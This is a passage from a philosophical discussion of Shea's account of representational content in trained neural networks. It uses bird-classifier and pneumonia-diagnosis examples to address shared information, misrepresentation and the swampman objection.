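The earlier states differ in that the shape system's state responds to short bills and the plumage system's responds to black caps. If short bills and black caps always occur together in the training pictures, each state carries complete Shannon information about both. But the shape system succeeds because its state varies with bills, and it doesn't use caps to reach its answer, so the state represents the bill. On Shea's account, the two systems therefore represent different things on the way to the same conclusion, even if their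 cues always occur together. This is close to the idea that sharing information means relying on the same cues, but the account also explains why the two conclusions can have the same content.

It also explains how a system can be wrong. When the plumage system is shown an Ovenbird and produces its "thrush" state, the state is false because it still represents a thrush, the content it acquired in training. If the state's content were defined as whatever now produces it, the state would represent only a bird that looks like this, and would be true.

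The usual objection to such accounts is that they make content depend on history. If a random process produced an exact copy of the shape system, the copy would work equally well without having been trained. Philosophers call this a swampman objection, after Donald Davidson's example in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates a duplicate of a man. Shea accepts that content depends partly on development. He argues that dropping this dependence would weaken the reasons for attributing content to a network at all.

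On this account, a late state in either the lung-based or the token-based network may represent pneumonia, because both networks learned from correct diagnoses. It may do so even at another hospital with different tokens, where the token-based network's state would often be false. The hospital would still have to find out what the earlier states represent.
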